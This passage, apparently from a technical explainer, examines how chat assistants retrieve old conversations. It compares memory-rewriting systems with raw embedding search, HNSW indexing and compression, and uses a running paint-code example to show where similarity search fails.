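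*Back to Basics* had also favoured the original text, in April 2026, but it is weaker evidence on this question because it tested its own method. That method clearly beat the best rival on LoCoMo, where its answers shared more words with the correct ones (a score of 22.7 against 17.7). The two were nearly tied on LongMemEval-S, and GPT-4o gave the rival's answers higher marks on Long-MT-Bench+.

The two studies also differ on what the model should read. Zhou and colleagues got their best result from ten separate messages, while *Back to Basics* supplies three trimmed conversations, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. The trimmed conversation looks safer for a remark that depends on its surroundings as much as the one about W-140 does.

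### Handing the model the right items

A rewriting system can answer wrongly because its stored items no longer contain the fact or because the search failed to find it. Zhou and colleagues separated these two causes by skipping the search. BEAM-100K marks which messages support each answer, so the researchers gave the model either those messages or the items each system had made from them.

The model scored 77.7% with the original messages. It did about as well with the items from MemoryBank (79.5%) and A-Mem (78.8%), but much worse with those from LightMem (68.5%), SimpleMem (62.1%), Mem0 (59.1%) and HyperMem (55.0%). Better search alone could not close the gap for those four. MemoryBank's good result partly supports keeping the transcript, because MemoryBank stores the original exchanges next to its summaries.

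All four did much worse than the original messages on questions like the one about paint, where a fact had changed. On the 40 questions of that type, the original messages scored 72.5%, LightMem's items 53.8% and Mem0's 32.5%. *Reproducing LightMem* found a similar overall gap on LongMemEval-S, with 89.0% for the original messages and 77.7% for LightMem's version.

Some of this is due to the model that wrote the stored items. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, Mem0's ordinary score on BEAM-100K rose from 42.7% to 54.2%. The other five systems' scores rose or fell by about five points or less, and none of the six scored higher than raw search. Messages are also matched to items only roughly. For example, a HyperMem item counts as right if it came from the same session as the supporting message, even if it doesn't mention the fact.

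Search errors lowered scores even more than rewriting did. With their best search settings, MemoryBank and A-Mem scored 21 to 22 points lower than when they were given the right items, and raw search over single messages fell short by a similar amount. A developer who already keeps the transcript therefore has more to gain from improving search than from reorganising the store.

### Where rewriting helped, and what it cost

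Rewriting did best at abstention. With 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, the best rewriting system correctly declined to answer 76.7% of the unanswerable questions in LongMemEval-S and the best raw search 70.0%, a difference of two questions out of thirty. The gap on BEAM-100K was wider, 76.2% against 61.2%, but also based on few questions. The comparison favours rewriting because it takes the best of six rewriting systems and the best of only three raw searches for each type of question.

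Compact facts also help when the model can't take in much text. With Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, rewriting scored higher on LongMemEval-S at every text limit. In *Reproducing LightMem*, LightMem beat raw search by an average of 5.5 points when each question came with about 330 tokens, but the lead disappeared at about 935 tokens. This matters more for an assistant that runs on a phone than for one in a data centre.

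He and colleagues tested eleven rewriting systems with three answering models. On LongMemEval-S, none of the eleven beat two rounds of raw search with any of the models. But MINT-Eval's questions involve many similar facts that are easy to confuse, somewhat like a history with several paint codes. There, two of the systems beat raw search by three to four points when GPT-5.6 Luna was answering.

*EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) argues for structured storage, based on a system Acuña built. The system, Engrama, stores people, events and areas of life as a network of linked items. On 30 questions that join different areas of a person's life, it scored 65.3%, against 62.9% for GPT-4o with the full history and 52.7% for Mem0. Its lead over the full history amounts to less than one question. Engrama cost about a fifth as much to run as GPT-4o with the full history, not counting the cost of building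 the network.

For one LongMemEval-S history, that work took LightMem 109 model calls and about six minutes on an H100, a data-centre chip. A-Mem took 988 calls and over three and a half hours. If the time grew in proportion to length, the invented user's 1,200 conversations would take LightMem about three hours and A-Mem more than four days. A product would spread this over the months in which the chats took place. Raw search needs only an embedding for each passage, with no model calls to write anything.

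LightMem offsets some of this by sending less text with each question. *Reproducing LightMem* puts the break-even point at about 321 questions on the same history, counting tokens alone. A longer history takes more preparation but doesn't increase the saving per question, so at the same rates the invented user would have to ask around 10,000 questions about old chats to break even. The trade-off looks better for a product like ChatGPT, which already uses a model to read past chats and maintain a profile, and could extract facts in the same pass.

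A program can search the facts and the transcript together. He et al. added the original text to the search of three rewriting systems and had the program rank everything in one list. With the model Qwen3.6-27B on LongMemEval-S, SimpleMem rose from 73.6% to 82.8%, Mem-T from 75.0% to 80.0% and MemoryOS from 73.4% to 76.4%. Two rounds of raw search scored 81.4%, slightly below SimpleMem with the transcript. For the paint question, a fact might supply the words "hallway paint", and the transcript would still have the code as the user typed it.

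### Giving the model the whole history

The 22.2% that Zhou and colleagues got by pasting in the history mostly reflects the model they used, so it isn't decisive evidence against doing so. In *Reproducing LightMem*, the same model answered 60.8% of questions correctly when it received all the user's messages and none of the assistant's, about 19,000 tokens in total. That test left out the questions about the assistant's remarks and used a different model as judge, but those changes are unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 40 points. The model can handle a moderately long prompt but fails on one of 96,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues also capped the history at 100,000 tokens, which cut off the oldest part of many histories.

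Stronger models do much better. He and colleagues ran LongMemEval-S with three:

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58.6% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| One round of raw search | 70.2% | 77.6% | 82.0% |
| Two rounds of raw search | 72.2% | 81.4% | 90.0% |
| Only the text containing the evidence | 73.4% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 100 of the questions, and got two more right with the full history than with a single search. It did better than either with two rounds of search. On MINT-Eval, the full history scored highest, with 39.7% against 34.5% for two rounds of search. GPT-5.6 Luna was the strongest model in the study and ran at its low reasoning setting, so today's best models may well do even better with a full history.

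Pasting in the whole history tends to work better when the history is short. In *EngramaBench*, GPT-4o with the full history scored 61.9% overall, compared with 53.7% for Engrama and 48.1% for Mem0. Each history contained only 20 conversations and cost about two cents to send.

Keeping only the most recent messages takes less storage, but it fails for old facts. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) tested this on LoCoMo, where the answer is often many sessions back. A window of recent messages had a recall@5 of at most 0.5%, while search over the raw conversation reached 57.3%.

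All these tests probably make raw search look somewhat better than it is. Models wrote much of the text in LongMemEval's conversations, and the surrounding chats were chosen not to contradict the answer. He and colleagues found that on some memory tests a crude search for rare words was enough to answer more than half the questions correctly. Someone redecorating a flat produces a much more confusing history, with a bedroom colour, two rejected samples and a tin of primer, and it may be thirty times as long. The invented user's 3.6 million tokens would not fit in the context window anyway. But a strong model could reasonably read all of someone's forty or fifty old chats, about the size of a LongMemEval-S history, if the provider were willing to pay for it.

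## Turning passages into vectors, and what similarity misses

When a chat history is too long to paste into the prompt, most memory systems rank its passages by comparing their embeddings with the question's. An embedding is a list of numbers. A given embedding model produces a list of the same length for every text, from 384 numbers in small models to 4,096 in some large ones.

A question and a passage can match this way without sharing a word. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) gives the example of "OKC", whose vector is close to that of "Oklahoma City". The age of a passage doesn't affect the match, which helps explain why embedding search did so well on old facts in Cherif's tests. But it also means that the March choice of W-104 matches the question in November as well as it would have in April, regardless of what the user wrote in May.

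### Training on pairs

Developers often start from an existing language model and train it further on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Along with each pair, the model gets passages that do not answer the question, often just the answers to other questions in the same batch. Training pulls the vectors of a matching pair together and pushes the others away. It does so by reducing a number called the contrastive loss, which *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) gives in this form:

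$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,c^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q,c^+)/\tau)+\sum_{c^-}\exp(s(q,c^-)/\tau)}$$

- $L$ is the loss.
- $q$ is the question, $c^+$ is the passage that matches it, and $c^-$ is any passage that does not. The sign $\sum$ adds up the terms for all the non-matching passages.
- $s(q,c)$ is the similarity between the vectors of $q$ and $c$.
- $\tau$ (tau), the temperature, is a small positive number. The smaller it is, the more a slight difference in similarity counts.
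- $\exp$ is the exponential function, which makes every term positive, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The fraction is the matching passage's share of the total. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the match has a similarity of 0.8 and the only non-match has 0.6. The match then gets 88% of the total and the loss is 0.13. If the two similarities were swapped, the match would get 12% and the loss would be 2.13, so training would adjust the weights much more.

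A model can greatly reduce this loss just by learning what texts are about. If the other passages in a batch deal with tax returns and football, the topic alone separates them from a passage on hall paint. Developers can also add harder non-matches, which *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists among the changes that have improved search. But the formula has no term for whether a statement is true, which flat it concerns or when someone wrote it. The model learns such distinctions only if the training pairs depend on them.

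### Why W-104 ranks first

The similarity $s$ is usually the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i\,p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i^2}}$$

Here $q$ and $p$ are the vectors of the question and the passage, $d$ is their dimension (how many numbers each contains), and $q_i$ and $p_i$ are the numbers in position $i$. The top line multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so only direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

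Most embedding models produce vectors of length 1, so the denominator in the cosine formula is 1. Ranking these vectors by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by straight-line distance.

With three invented numbers per text, the paint example looks like this:

| Text | Hall | Paint | Furnishings | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The November question | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | |
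| March: the choice of W-104 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 |
| May: the switch to W-140, in the sofa chat | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| A chat about hallway lights | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

For the March passage, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. For May it is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.48 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80. (The column labels are part of the invention. In a real model, a single position seldom has a meaning that anyone can name.)

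The outdated answer ranks first. The mention of the sofa lowers the May passage's score by giving it 0.6 for furnishings. Its numbers for hall and paint are in the same proportion as the question's, so without the 0.6 it would point in exactly the same direction as the question and score 1.00.

In a store of three passages, retrieving the top two would still return both remarks, and the model could compare their dates. In a store of 20,000, a dozen other passages about painting the hall might score between 0.80 and 0.96 and push the May passage out of the top ten. The assistant would then confidently answer "W-104".

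Recall is approximate at this step partly because the program computes the May passage's vector in May, six months before anyone asks about paint, and that one vector also has to serve for later questions about fabric and delivery dates. A person searching with the question in mind could go straight to the one sentence that matters. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* calls this limit the "single-vector bottleneck", in which two texts can get a high score because they are related overall, even if the passage lacks the detail that the question needs.

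Similarity search can rank a needed fact far below the top results. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) replayed LongMemEval histories through Mem0 and found 18 stored facts that the answers required but the search never returned. Their median rank was 139 out of 291, about what a random order would give. Their similarities to the question all lay between 0.45 and 0.60, although some ranked 15th and others near the bottom. A somewhat larger top-k would have recovered few of them, and no cut-off score would have separated them from the other stored facts. The researchers picked out these failures, so the 18 cases do not show how often search fails this way.

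Some useful memories are not similar to the question at all. If the invented user asks what to get from the hardware shop on Saturday, a tin of W-140 may well be the best answer, but the question mentions neither paint nor the hall. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls such links associative and reports that current memory systems generally miss them. When the paper's system stores a memory, it tries to predict the situations in which someone might need it.

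### Opposites, numbers, codes and names

A passage that rejects W-104 has the same topic as one that chooses it, and embedding models tend to place the two close together. The NevIR test measures this with pairs of documents that are nearly identical except for a negation. Each document has a query that fits only that document. A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing would score 25%.

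*Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on newer models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6% and the smaller version 16.2%. Scores can fall below chance because a model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and gets no credit. The best embedding model, GritLM-7B, scored 39.0%. Training on NevIR's own examples raised one embedding model's score to about 50%, but the model did not improve on a different test of negation and became worse at ordinary search.

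Those models date from early 2025 or before. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, using about 63,000 pairs of documents. Each pair consisted of an original and a copy in which a language model had reversed one claim. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 58% of pairs and a Jina model did so in 56%, and the two documents' scores were nearly equal. The queries asked about the general topic rather than a particular version, so a near-tie is not an error in itself. But if "we chose W-104" and "we dropped W-104" score almost the same, their order in the results is close to random.

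BM25 scored the original higher in 84% of those pairs. This is probably due more to the words the edits removed than to negation, because TF-IDF, an older keyword formula, got only 2% on NevIR.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested thirteen models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", with two answers that differed only in the figure, 20% or 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on numbers like 0.8, at 62%, and scored at chance on four-digit whole numbers. They also treated the same value differently depending on its format, such as 8% and 0.08.

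This test is only indirect evidence about codes, because working out that 20 is more than 15 is harder for a model than registering that W-140 and W-104 are different. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) still suggests a reason to expect trouble with codes. A model compresses text according to the patterns in its training data, and it has probably seen very little of any one paint code.

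Embedding search can do worse than keyword search when a query contains a rare identifier. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of code search, includes a query that names a function called simplify_regexp. BM25 keyword search scored a perfect 1.00 on it, and embedding search scored 0.33. Embedding search scored 1.00 on a query made of common words, and it also led overall in nearly every collection. The researchers chose these queries as illustrations, so the scores don't show how often such results occur.

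*Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) tests a problem closer to the paint example. Its questions name a software package or the official code of a security flaw, and the right result is the later announcement that supersedes the original report. Embedding search failed on 87% of real questions, because the questions resembled the reports of the flaw more than the announcements of the fix. The embedding models were fairly old, and newer ones might do better. A simple program that looked up the names and codes in each question got a perfect score. In the paint example, too, the older passage resembles the question more than the passage that overrides it does. But the November question contains no code, so a lookup would help only with a question like "Where did we use W-140?"

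Embedding search can miss even short passages that contain the query's exact words. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) tested search over image captions and found such misses in embedding models, including some with seven or eight billion weights. BM25 did better than these models on queries about particular things and far worse on abstract ones.

Embedding search can miss misspelled names, but the loss in accuracy can be small. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* notes that the embedding of a misspelling such as "Montegomery" may not be close to that of "Montgomery", while a comparison of letter sequences matches them easily. Yet on one set of place names, dropping the letter comparison lowered accuracy by only about a point, as long as the embedding search returned twice as many candidates.

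### How many combinations fit in a vector

Better training might reduce all of these errors. But *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves that no training can make a vector of fixed size represent every possible combination of relevant passages.

Suppose a store has $n$ passages, and for any set of $k$ of them there should be some question that returns exactly that set. Suppose also that every wanted passage has to outscore every unwanted one by at least $2\gamma$ (gamma), so that small errors do not upset the order. Then the dimension $d$ must satisfy:

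$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The left side is the number of sets of $k$ passages one can pick from $n$. Each set needs its own question vector, and the required gap in scores means these vectors must be a minimum distance apart. A sphere of a given dimension can hold only a limited number of points that far apart, so more sets need more dimensions.

The invented user is well within this limit. With 20,000 passages and $\gamma$ at 0.1, a value Weller and colleagues consider typical, the formula requires at least 8 dimensions for every possible pair of passages and about 35 for every possible set of ten. The smallest embedding models in common use have 384. The formula gives only a minimum, and when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, they needed several times more dimensions than that. Even so, they project from those experiments that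 1,024 dimensions are enough for every pair among about four million documents. The limit matters more for a web search engine that has to be able to return any set of a thousand pages.

The researchers also built a test called LIMIT, which looks easy. It has 50,000 short profiles of people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has exactly two correct answers, all drawn from the same group of 46 people, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that group.

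The best embedding models found less than about 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results. In a smaller version of the test with only 46 profiles, no model found as many as 60% of the right ones in its top two results. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full test. But when the researchers replaced the words for what people liked with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by 89%, compared with 39% for a Qwen3 embedding model.

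The theorem is sound, but it does not explain these results. Archish S and colleagues pointed out that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough in principle when each question has $k$ relevant documents, which makes five for LIMIT. The original researchers fitted the small version into 12. Models with up to 4,096 dimensions still failed it, so something other than the number of dimensions must be responsible. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, found that the dimension needed for the widest possible gap in scores between relevant and irrelevant documents grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents, so each tenfold increase in the store adds about the same number of dimensions. This helps explain why vectors of about a thousand numbers work on very large collections.

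Archish S and colleagues attribute embedding models' poor results on LIMIT to unfamiliar material. Each LIMIT profile lists 48 unrelated things, which ordinary documents rarely do. After further training on part of LIMIT, the share of the right profiles that one kind of embedding model ranked in the top ten rose from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had tried something similar, reached only 2.8% and concluded that unfamiliarity was not the cause. Weller and colleagues' training examples left out everything the test questions asked about, while Archish S and colleagues split LIMIT's own questions at random, which probably made their test easier. Their extra training also lowered the model's recall on an ordinary search test by more than 40%.

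Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the stored vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate the best possible vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors could find more than 95% of the relevant documents, while the question vectors produced by real embedding models rarely found more than half. Because the calculation used the answers, it was bound to do well when only a few documents were relevant, and no practical system should expect to reach 95%. Still, the result shows that much better retrieval was possible with the same stored vectors, and that much of the difficulty lay in turning the question into the right vector.

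The most useful result in this dispute for storing conversations may be a simple model of noise by Archish S and colleagues. They estimated the chance that a random wrong document outscores the right one when each document lists $m$ separate things and the question asks about one of them. With one $d$-dimensional vector per document, this chance shrinks roughly as $\exp(-d/m)$, leaving out constants. A passage that covers twice as many subjects therefore needs about twice as many dimensions to keep the chance of error the same. A larger store also contains more wrong passages that could outscore the right one by chance. When the researchers mixed a million unrelated passages into a small scientific collection, recall in the top ten fell by roughly 20%. Both problems affect a long, rambling sofa chat in a history of 1,200 conversations.

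### Several vectors, or a second look

Weller and colleagues discuss three alternatives to a single vector. One is keyword search. Another is to store a vector for every token in a passage. For each token of the question, the program finds the most similar token in the passage, then adds up those best scores:

$$S(Q,P)=\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; q_i\cdot p_j$$

Here $Q$ and $P$ are the question and the passage, $q_i$ is the vector of the question's $i$-th token, $p_j$ is the vector of the passage's $j$-th token, and the dot is the same sum of products as in the cosine formula. "Hall" in the November question could closely match "hall" in the May passage, and the sentences about linen and delivery dates would lower the score much less.

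Wikum and colleagues trained such a model on some of the LIMIT questions, and it found 99.8% of the right profiles for the rest. A large single-vector model with the same kind of training found 6.8%.

The advantage also has a mathematical basis. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) showed that sets of vectors can express similarities that a single vector of comparable total size cannot. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) then constructed search tasks in which a single vector must grow exponentially to rank the documents correctly, while a set of vectors grows far more slowly.

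This method needs much more storage. The invented user's history would need about 3.6 million vectors instead of 20,000, although compression can reduce the space they take. The method also doesn't fix every weakness. Two well-known models of this kind still scored below chance on NevIR, at 12.8% and 19.8%.

The remaining option is to search with single vectors first, then have a slower model, called a reranker, read the question with each of the best passages and reorder them. Because it processes both texts together, it can account for a "not" or a code that the stored vector blurred. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 profiles of the small LIMIT test and answered all 1,000 questions correctly. On NevIR, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 77.3% as a reranker. But a reranker can only reorder what the first search returns. Given the top 100 facts from Mem0, a reranker would have missed at least half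 of the 18 facts that *Causal Memory Policy* traced.

### Whether good search scores carry over to memory

Developers often choose an embedding model by its results on MTEB, a widely used set of tests that includes ordinary passage search. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LMEB*, checked whether this is a good guide for memory systems. Their benchmark, the Long-horizon Memory Embedding Benchmark, combines 22 English datasets with 193 search tasks. It divides them into four types of memory:

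- Episodic memory covers particular events, with their times and places.
- Dialogue memory covers earlier conversations, and includes LoCoMo and LongMemEval.
- Semantic memory covers general facts from papers, reports and books.
- Procedural memory covers tools, skills and experience from past tasks.

The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as relevant items rank higher in the first ten results. The best of 30 embedding models averaged 61.4 over all the datasets. Dialogue, the type that includes the paint question, was the weakest for 24 of the models, and no model scored above 59.6 on it.

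Models that did well on ordinary search did not reliably do well on memory retrieval. The correlation between the models' scores on LMEB and on MTEB's search tests was 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For dialogue memory alone, it was 0.09. With only 30 models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Only procedural memory showed a clear relationship, at 0.54. The correlations might be higher in a sample with more bad models, but the MTEB ranking is little help to a developer choosing among good models for memory retrieval.

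Model size didn't reliably predict scores on dialogue memory either. The Qwen3 embedding model with 0.6 billion weights scored 51.0, the 4-billion version 43.6 and the 8-billion version 51.7. An older model with 0.4 billion weights, stella_en_400M_v5, beat all three with 55.8. This fits the uneven gains that Zhou and colleagues got from a newer embedding model.

Rerankers improved results more dependably. All 13 that Zhao and colleagues tried raised the overall average when reordering up to 100 results from the same first search. The best result on dialogue memory rose from 50.8 to 66.4.

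These scores measure only whether the right passages rank high, and language models wrote much of the test dialogue. The safest way to choose an embedding model is to test a few on conversations like those the assistant will store.

### Changing the embedding model

A developer who switches to a better embedding model has to embed every stored passage again, unless the new model was trained to work with the old one. Without that training, the similarity between a new question's vector and the old passage vectors is meaningless.

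Mixing vectors from the two models fails immediately if their lengths differ, because the program cannot compare 384 numbers with 1,024. If the lengths match, the search still runs but returns more or less arbitrary passages. If only the passages stored after the switch have new vectors, the assistant would find chats from after the switch and seem to have forgotten everything earlier.

Re-embedding one user's 3.6 million tokens is a small job, but a service with millions of users has to do it for each of them. A careful developer keeps the old index running until the new one is complete. Re-embedding also requires the original text of the passages, because the new model can't use the old vectors as input.

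## Searching the index

The simplest way to search the passages is to compare the question's vector with every passage's vector and keep the closest. Engineers call this exact, flat or brute-force search. It always finds the closest vectors, and one person's history is small enough to search this way. Faster methods can miss some close vectors and are mainly useful for much larger collections.

### Comparing the question with every passage

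If each vector has 1,024 numbers of four bytes, the invented user's 20,000 passages take up about 82 MB, and a search needs about 20 million multiplications. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) reports that an exact search over a million vectors of 128 numbers each took 94 milliseconds on a single processor thread. At that rate, searching the user's whole history would take about 15 milliseconds, far less time than the model needs to write its answer.

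For 100 million such users, the vectors fill about 8 petabytes. Holding them all in memory would take roughly 8,000 servers with a terabyte of memory each. A provider could keep the vectors on disk and load one user's 82 MB only when that user asks about an old chat, but 8 petabytes of fast disk is still expensive. The provider therefore has good reason to compress the vectors even if it never needs a faster search.

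### Following links from passage to passage

An approximate index saves time by comparing the question with only a small part of the collection. The best-known one is HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which Malkov and Yashunin introduced. *ANN Search* (Dimitropoulos, 2026) lists it as the default in several widely used databases, including PostgreSQL and Elasticsearch.

HNSW links each passage to a few others with similar vectors. The bottom layer of the index contains every passage. A random draw decides which passages also appear in the layers above, where links cover longer distances. With a typical setting, about one passage in 16 also appears in the next layer up, so an index of 20,000 passages would have about 1,250 in the second layer, 78 in the third and 5 in the fourth.

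A search then goes like this:

1. It starts at a fixed passage in the top layer and compares the question with the passages linked to it.
2. It moves to the closest of them and repeats this until no linked passage is closer than the current one.
3. It drops to the same passage in the layer below and continues from there.
4. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best passages found so far, often a few hundred. It takes the closest passage whose links it has not yet followed and checks where they lead.
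5. It stops when every passage still waiting is further from the question than the worst one on the list, and returns the best k.

The search checks only the passages it reaches by following links, so it can miss a close one. Suppose it enters a dense group of chats about painting the hall. The May passage comes from the sofa chat, and most of its links go to other passages about furniture, which are further from the question than the paint chats are. The list may fill up with paint chats, and the search may stop before it follows any link to the May passage. That passage would then be missing from the results, even if it was the sixth most similar to the question.

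Keeping a longer list of candidates makes the search less likely to miss the closest matches but takes more comparisons. The results also depend on how items are linked. When Malkov and Yashunin linked each item only to its closest neighbours, searches of strongly clustered data got stuck at the edge of a cluster, so their method also picks links that lead in different directions.

Engineers usually use "recall" to mean the share of exact search's results that the faster search also returns. "Index recall" is a clearer name, because recall@k, as defined earlier, counts evidence passages. An index can have perfect index recall and still return nothing useful if the embedding model put the evidence far from the question.

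Three studies compared exact search with HNSW on real collections. Lin (2024), in *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, used 29 public collections of text. Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *GovScape*, used pages from US government documents, and Zhou, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VecDBLens*, searched for news photos by their captions. The machines and settings differed, so speeds are comparable only within a row:

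| Collection | Exact search, questions per second | HNSW, questions per second | What HNSW lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 forum posts (Lin) | 310 | 320 | Not reported |
| 500,000 document pages (Huang and colleagues) | 8 | 750 | 0.02% of the nearest neighbours |
| 528,000 news articles (Lin) | 57 | 150 | 0.1 points of a ranking score of 44.7 |
| About a million photos (*VecDBLens*) | 14 | 1,899 | 1% of the correct results |
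| 14.9 million biomedical articles (Lin) | 2.6 | 56 | 1.5 points of a ranking score of 41.5 |

At 23,000 items, about the size of the invented user's history, HNSW was not meaningfully faster. Lin saw no compelling reason to use it for collections of under a million documents. Lin also built each of the larger indexes five times and got slightly different results, because the building process is partly random. In principle, an assistant could find a chat one week and miss it the next because the provider had rebuilt the index.

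The main alternative to a graph index sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the clusters nearest the question. It tends to slow down sharply when the results have to be nearly complete. On 100 million vectors, *NeuRoute* (2026) reports that a cluster index answered 309 questions per second at 99.1% index recall, while HNSW, a graph index, answered 28,084 at 99.8%.

### Fitting the vectors into less space

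The mildest form of compression rounds each four-byte number to one byte, which cuts 82 MB to about 20 MB. Lin tried this with exact search on the 12 largest collections, and the ranking score fell by less than one point on all of them. Searches also became faster, by a quarter or more on most collections.

Product quantization saves much more space. The program cuts each vector into short pieces, for example 128 pieces of eight numbers. For each position, it has learned 256 typical pieces from the data, and it stores only the ID of the closest match, which takes one byte. The vector shrinks from 4,096 bytes to 128, the user's history to about 2.6 MB, and the 8 petabytes to roughly 260 terabytes.

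Another method, RaBitQ, reaches the same size by rotating each vector at random and keeping one bit per number. Dimitropoulos explains that its error has a guaranteed limit, which shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

The accuracy lost to heavy compression varies a lot. In *VecDBLens*, a cluster index with product quantization kept 79% of exact search's correct results on average, and 91% with the best settings for each collection. Huang and colleagues got 98.3% index recall with the same kind of index, which took up about half as much space as the uncompressed vectors. They chose it for their public search site because space was scarce, although HNSW was faster and more accurate in their test.

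Compression can be a particular problem for paint codes because it removes small differences between vectors, and the vectors for a passage about W-104 and one about W-140 differ only slightly to begin with. A common remedy is to pick a few hundred candidates by their compressed vectors, then rank them again using the full vectors, which can be stored on a slower disk.

HNSW's links also take up space, typically 60 to 450 bytes per item by Malkov and Yashunin's estimate. That is little compared with a full vector of 4,096 bytes, but the links may take more space than a vector compressed to 128 bytes.

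### Index errors and embedding errors

When a search fails to return the right passage, the cause may be the index or the embedding. A developer can tell which by running the same question through exact search. If exact search finds the passage, the index caused the miss; otherwise, changing the index settings won't help.

*VecDBLens* made this comparison for the news photos. Exact search put the right photo in the top ten for 29.9% of the captions, and HNSW did so for 29.6%. The embedding model therefore caused nearly all the failures. It would probably cause a smaller share of them in a chat history, because matching questions to chats is easier than matching captions to photos, but it would still cause far more than the index. A perfect index would not have helped with the needed facts that *Causal Memory Policy* found far down the ranking.

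For one person's history, the embedding therefore matters far more than the index. Exact search is practical at that size, so the index need not miss any results. If a provider uses HNSW, perhaps because it runs the same software for everything, a well-configured index should miss about one result in a hundred or fewer. Of the indexing choices here, only heavy compression without a second ranking could noticeably worsen the results.

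Dimitropoulos argues that even large index losses are harmless. To simulate missed passages, the experiment replaced up to six of the ten passages given to Llama 3.1 8B with the next-closest ones. On three sets of questions with human-written answers, a language model's grades for Llama's answers changed by less than 1%. But the next-closest passages often contain much the same information, and real index errors may do more harm. In the paint example, only one passage records the switch to W-140, so the next-closest passage, probably another chat about W-104, would not contain the answer.

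### Ten results, relevant or not

A search for the ten closest passages returns ten passages whatever the question. If the user asks about a boat they have never mentioned, the search still returns the ten passages closest to that topic, perhaps about a holiday or a bath. The model then has to detect that none of them answers the question.

Some search boxes show the same behaviour. Leviim (2026) reports in *How to Search Old Claude Conversations* that typing a made-up string into the search box in Claude's web app returned ten chats. Leviim sells a competing search tool, and the box is separate from the search the model runs, but the result is what one would expect from any ranking without a cut-off.

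A developer can set a similarity threshold and discard passages that score below it, but the right threshold is hard to choose. In the three-number example of the previous section, the March passage scored 0.96, the May passage 0.80 and a chat about hallway lights 0.64. A threshold of 0.70 would work well, discarding only the chat about lights. A threshold of 0.85 would also discard the May passage, which has the right answer, and leave only the March passage, which has W-104. The right threshold may be different for another question, and it will be different for another embedding model, because each model has its own typical range of scores.

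A low threshold is still useful because it removes the most obviously unrelated passages, but the program cannot use it to determine whether the remaining passages contain the answer.

### Counting and listing

The fixed k causes a different problem with questions such as "How many paint colours did we try?" If 14 passages each mention a different colour, a search that returns ten passages misses four of the colours, and the model may well count the rest and reply "ten".

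Raising k removes that limit, but each needed passage also has to rank high enough, and small chances of missing one add up. If the search finds each of three needed passages with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it finds all three with probability

$$0.8^3 = 0.512$$

or about half the time. With ten needed passages the figure is about 11%. Real searches are not quite so bad, because passages on the same subject tend to be found or missed together. The direction is right, though: a system that handles single facts well can be poor at totals.

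Results from Zhou and colleagues fit this pattern. With the best raw search and 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, the model answered 98.4% of LongMemEval-S questions about something the user said in a single conversation, but only 74.4% of questions that draw on several conversations. Some of that drop must come from the extra reasoning needed to combine what the model reads, not from the search.

An undercount is hard for the user to notice because a reply that lists four colours looks complete and the links under it lead to real chats. To count reliably, the program needs a method that returns every match, such as a plain text search for a code or a pass through all the conversations in date order. The model can also miss fewer matches by running several searches with different wording.

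### Filters by user, project and date

A search must never return another user's passages. The safest arrangement is a separate index for each user, which also keeps every index small enough for exact search.

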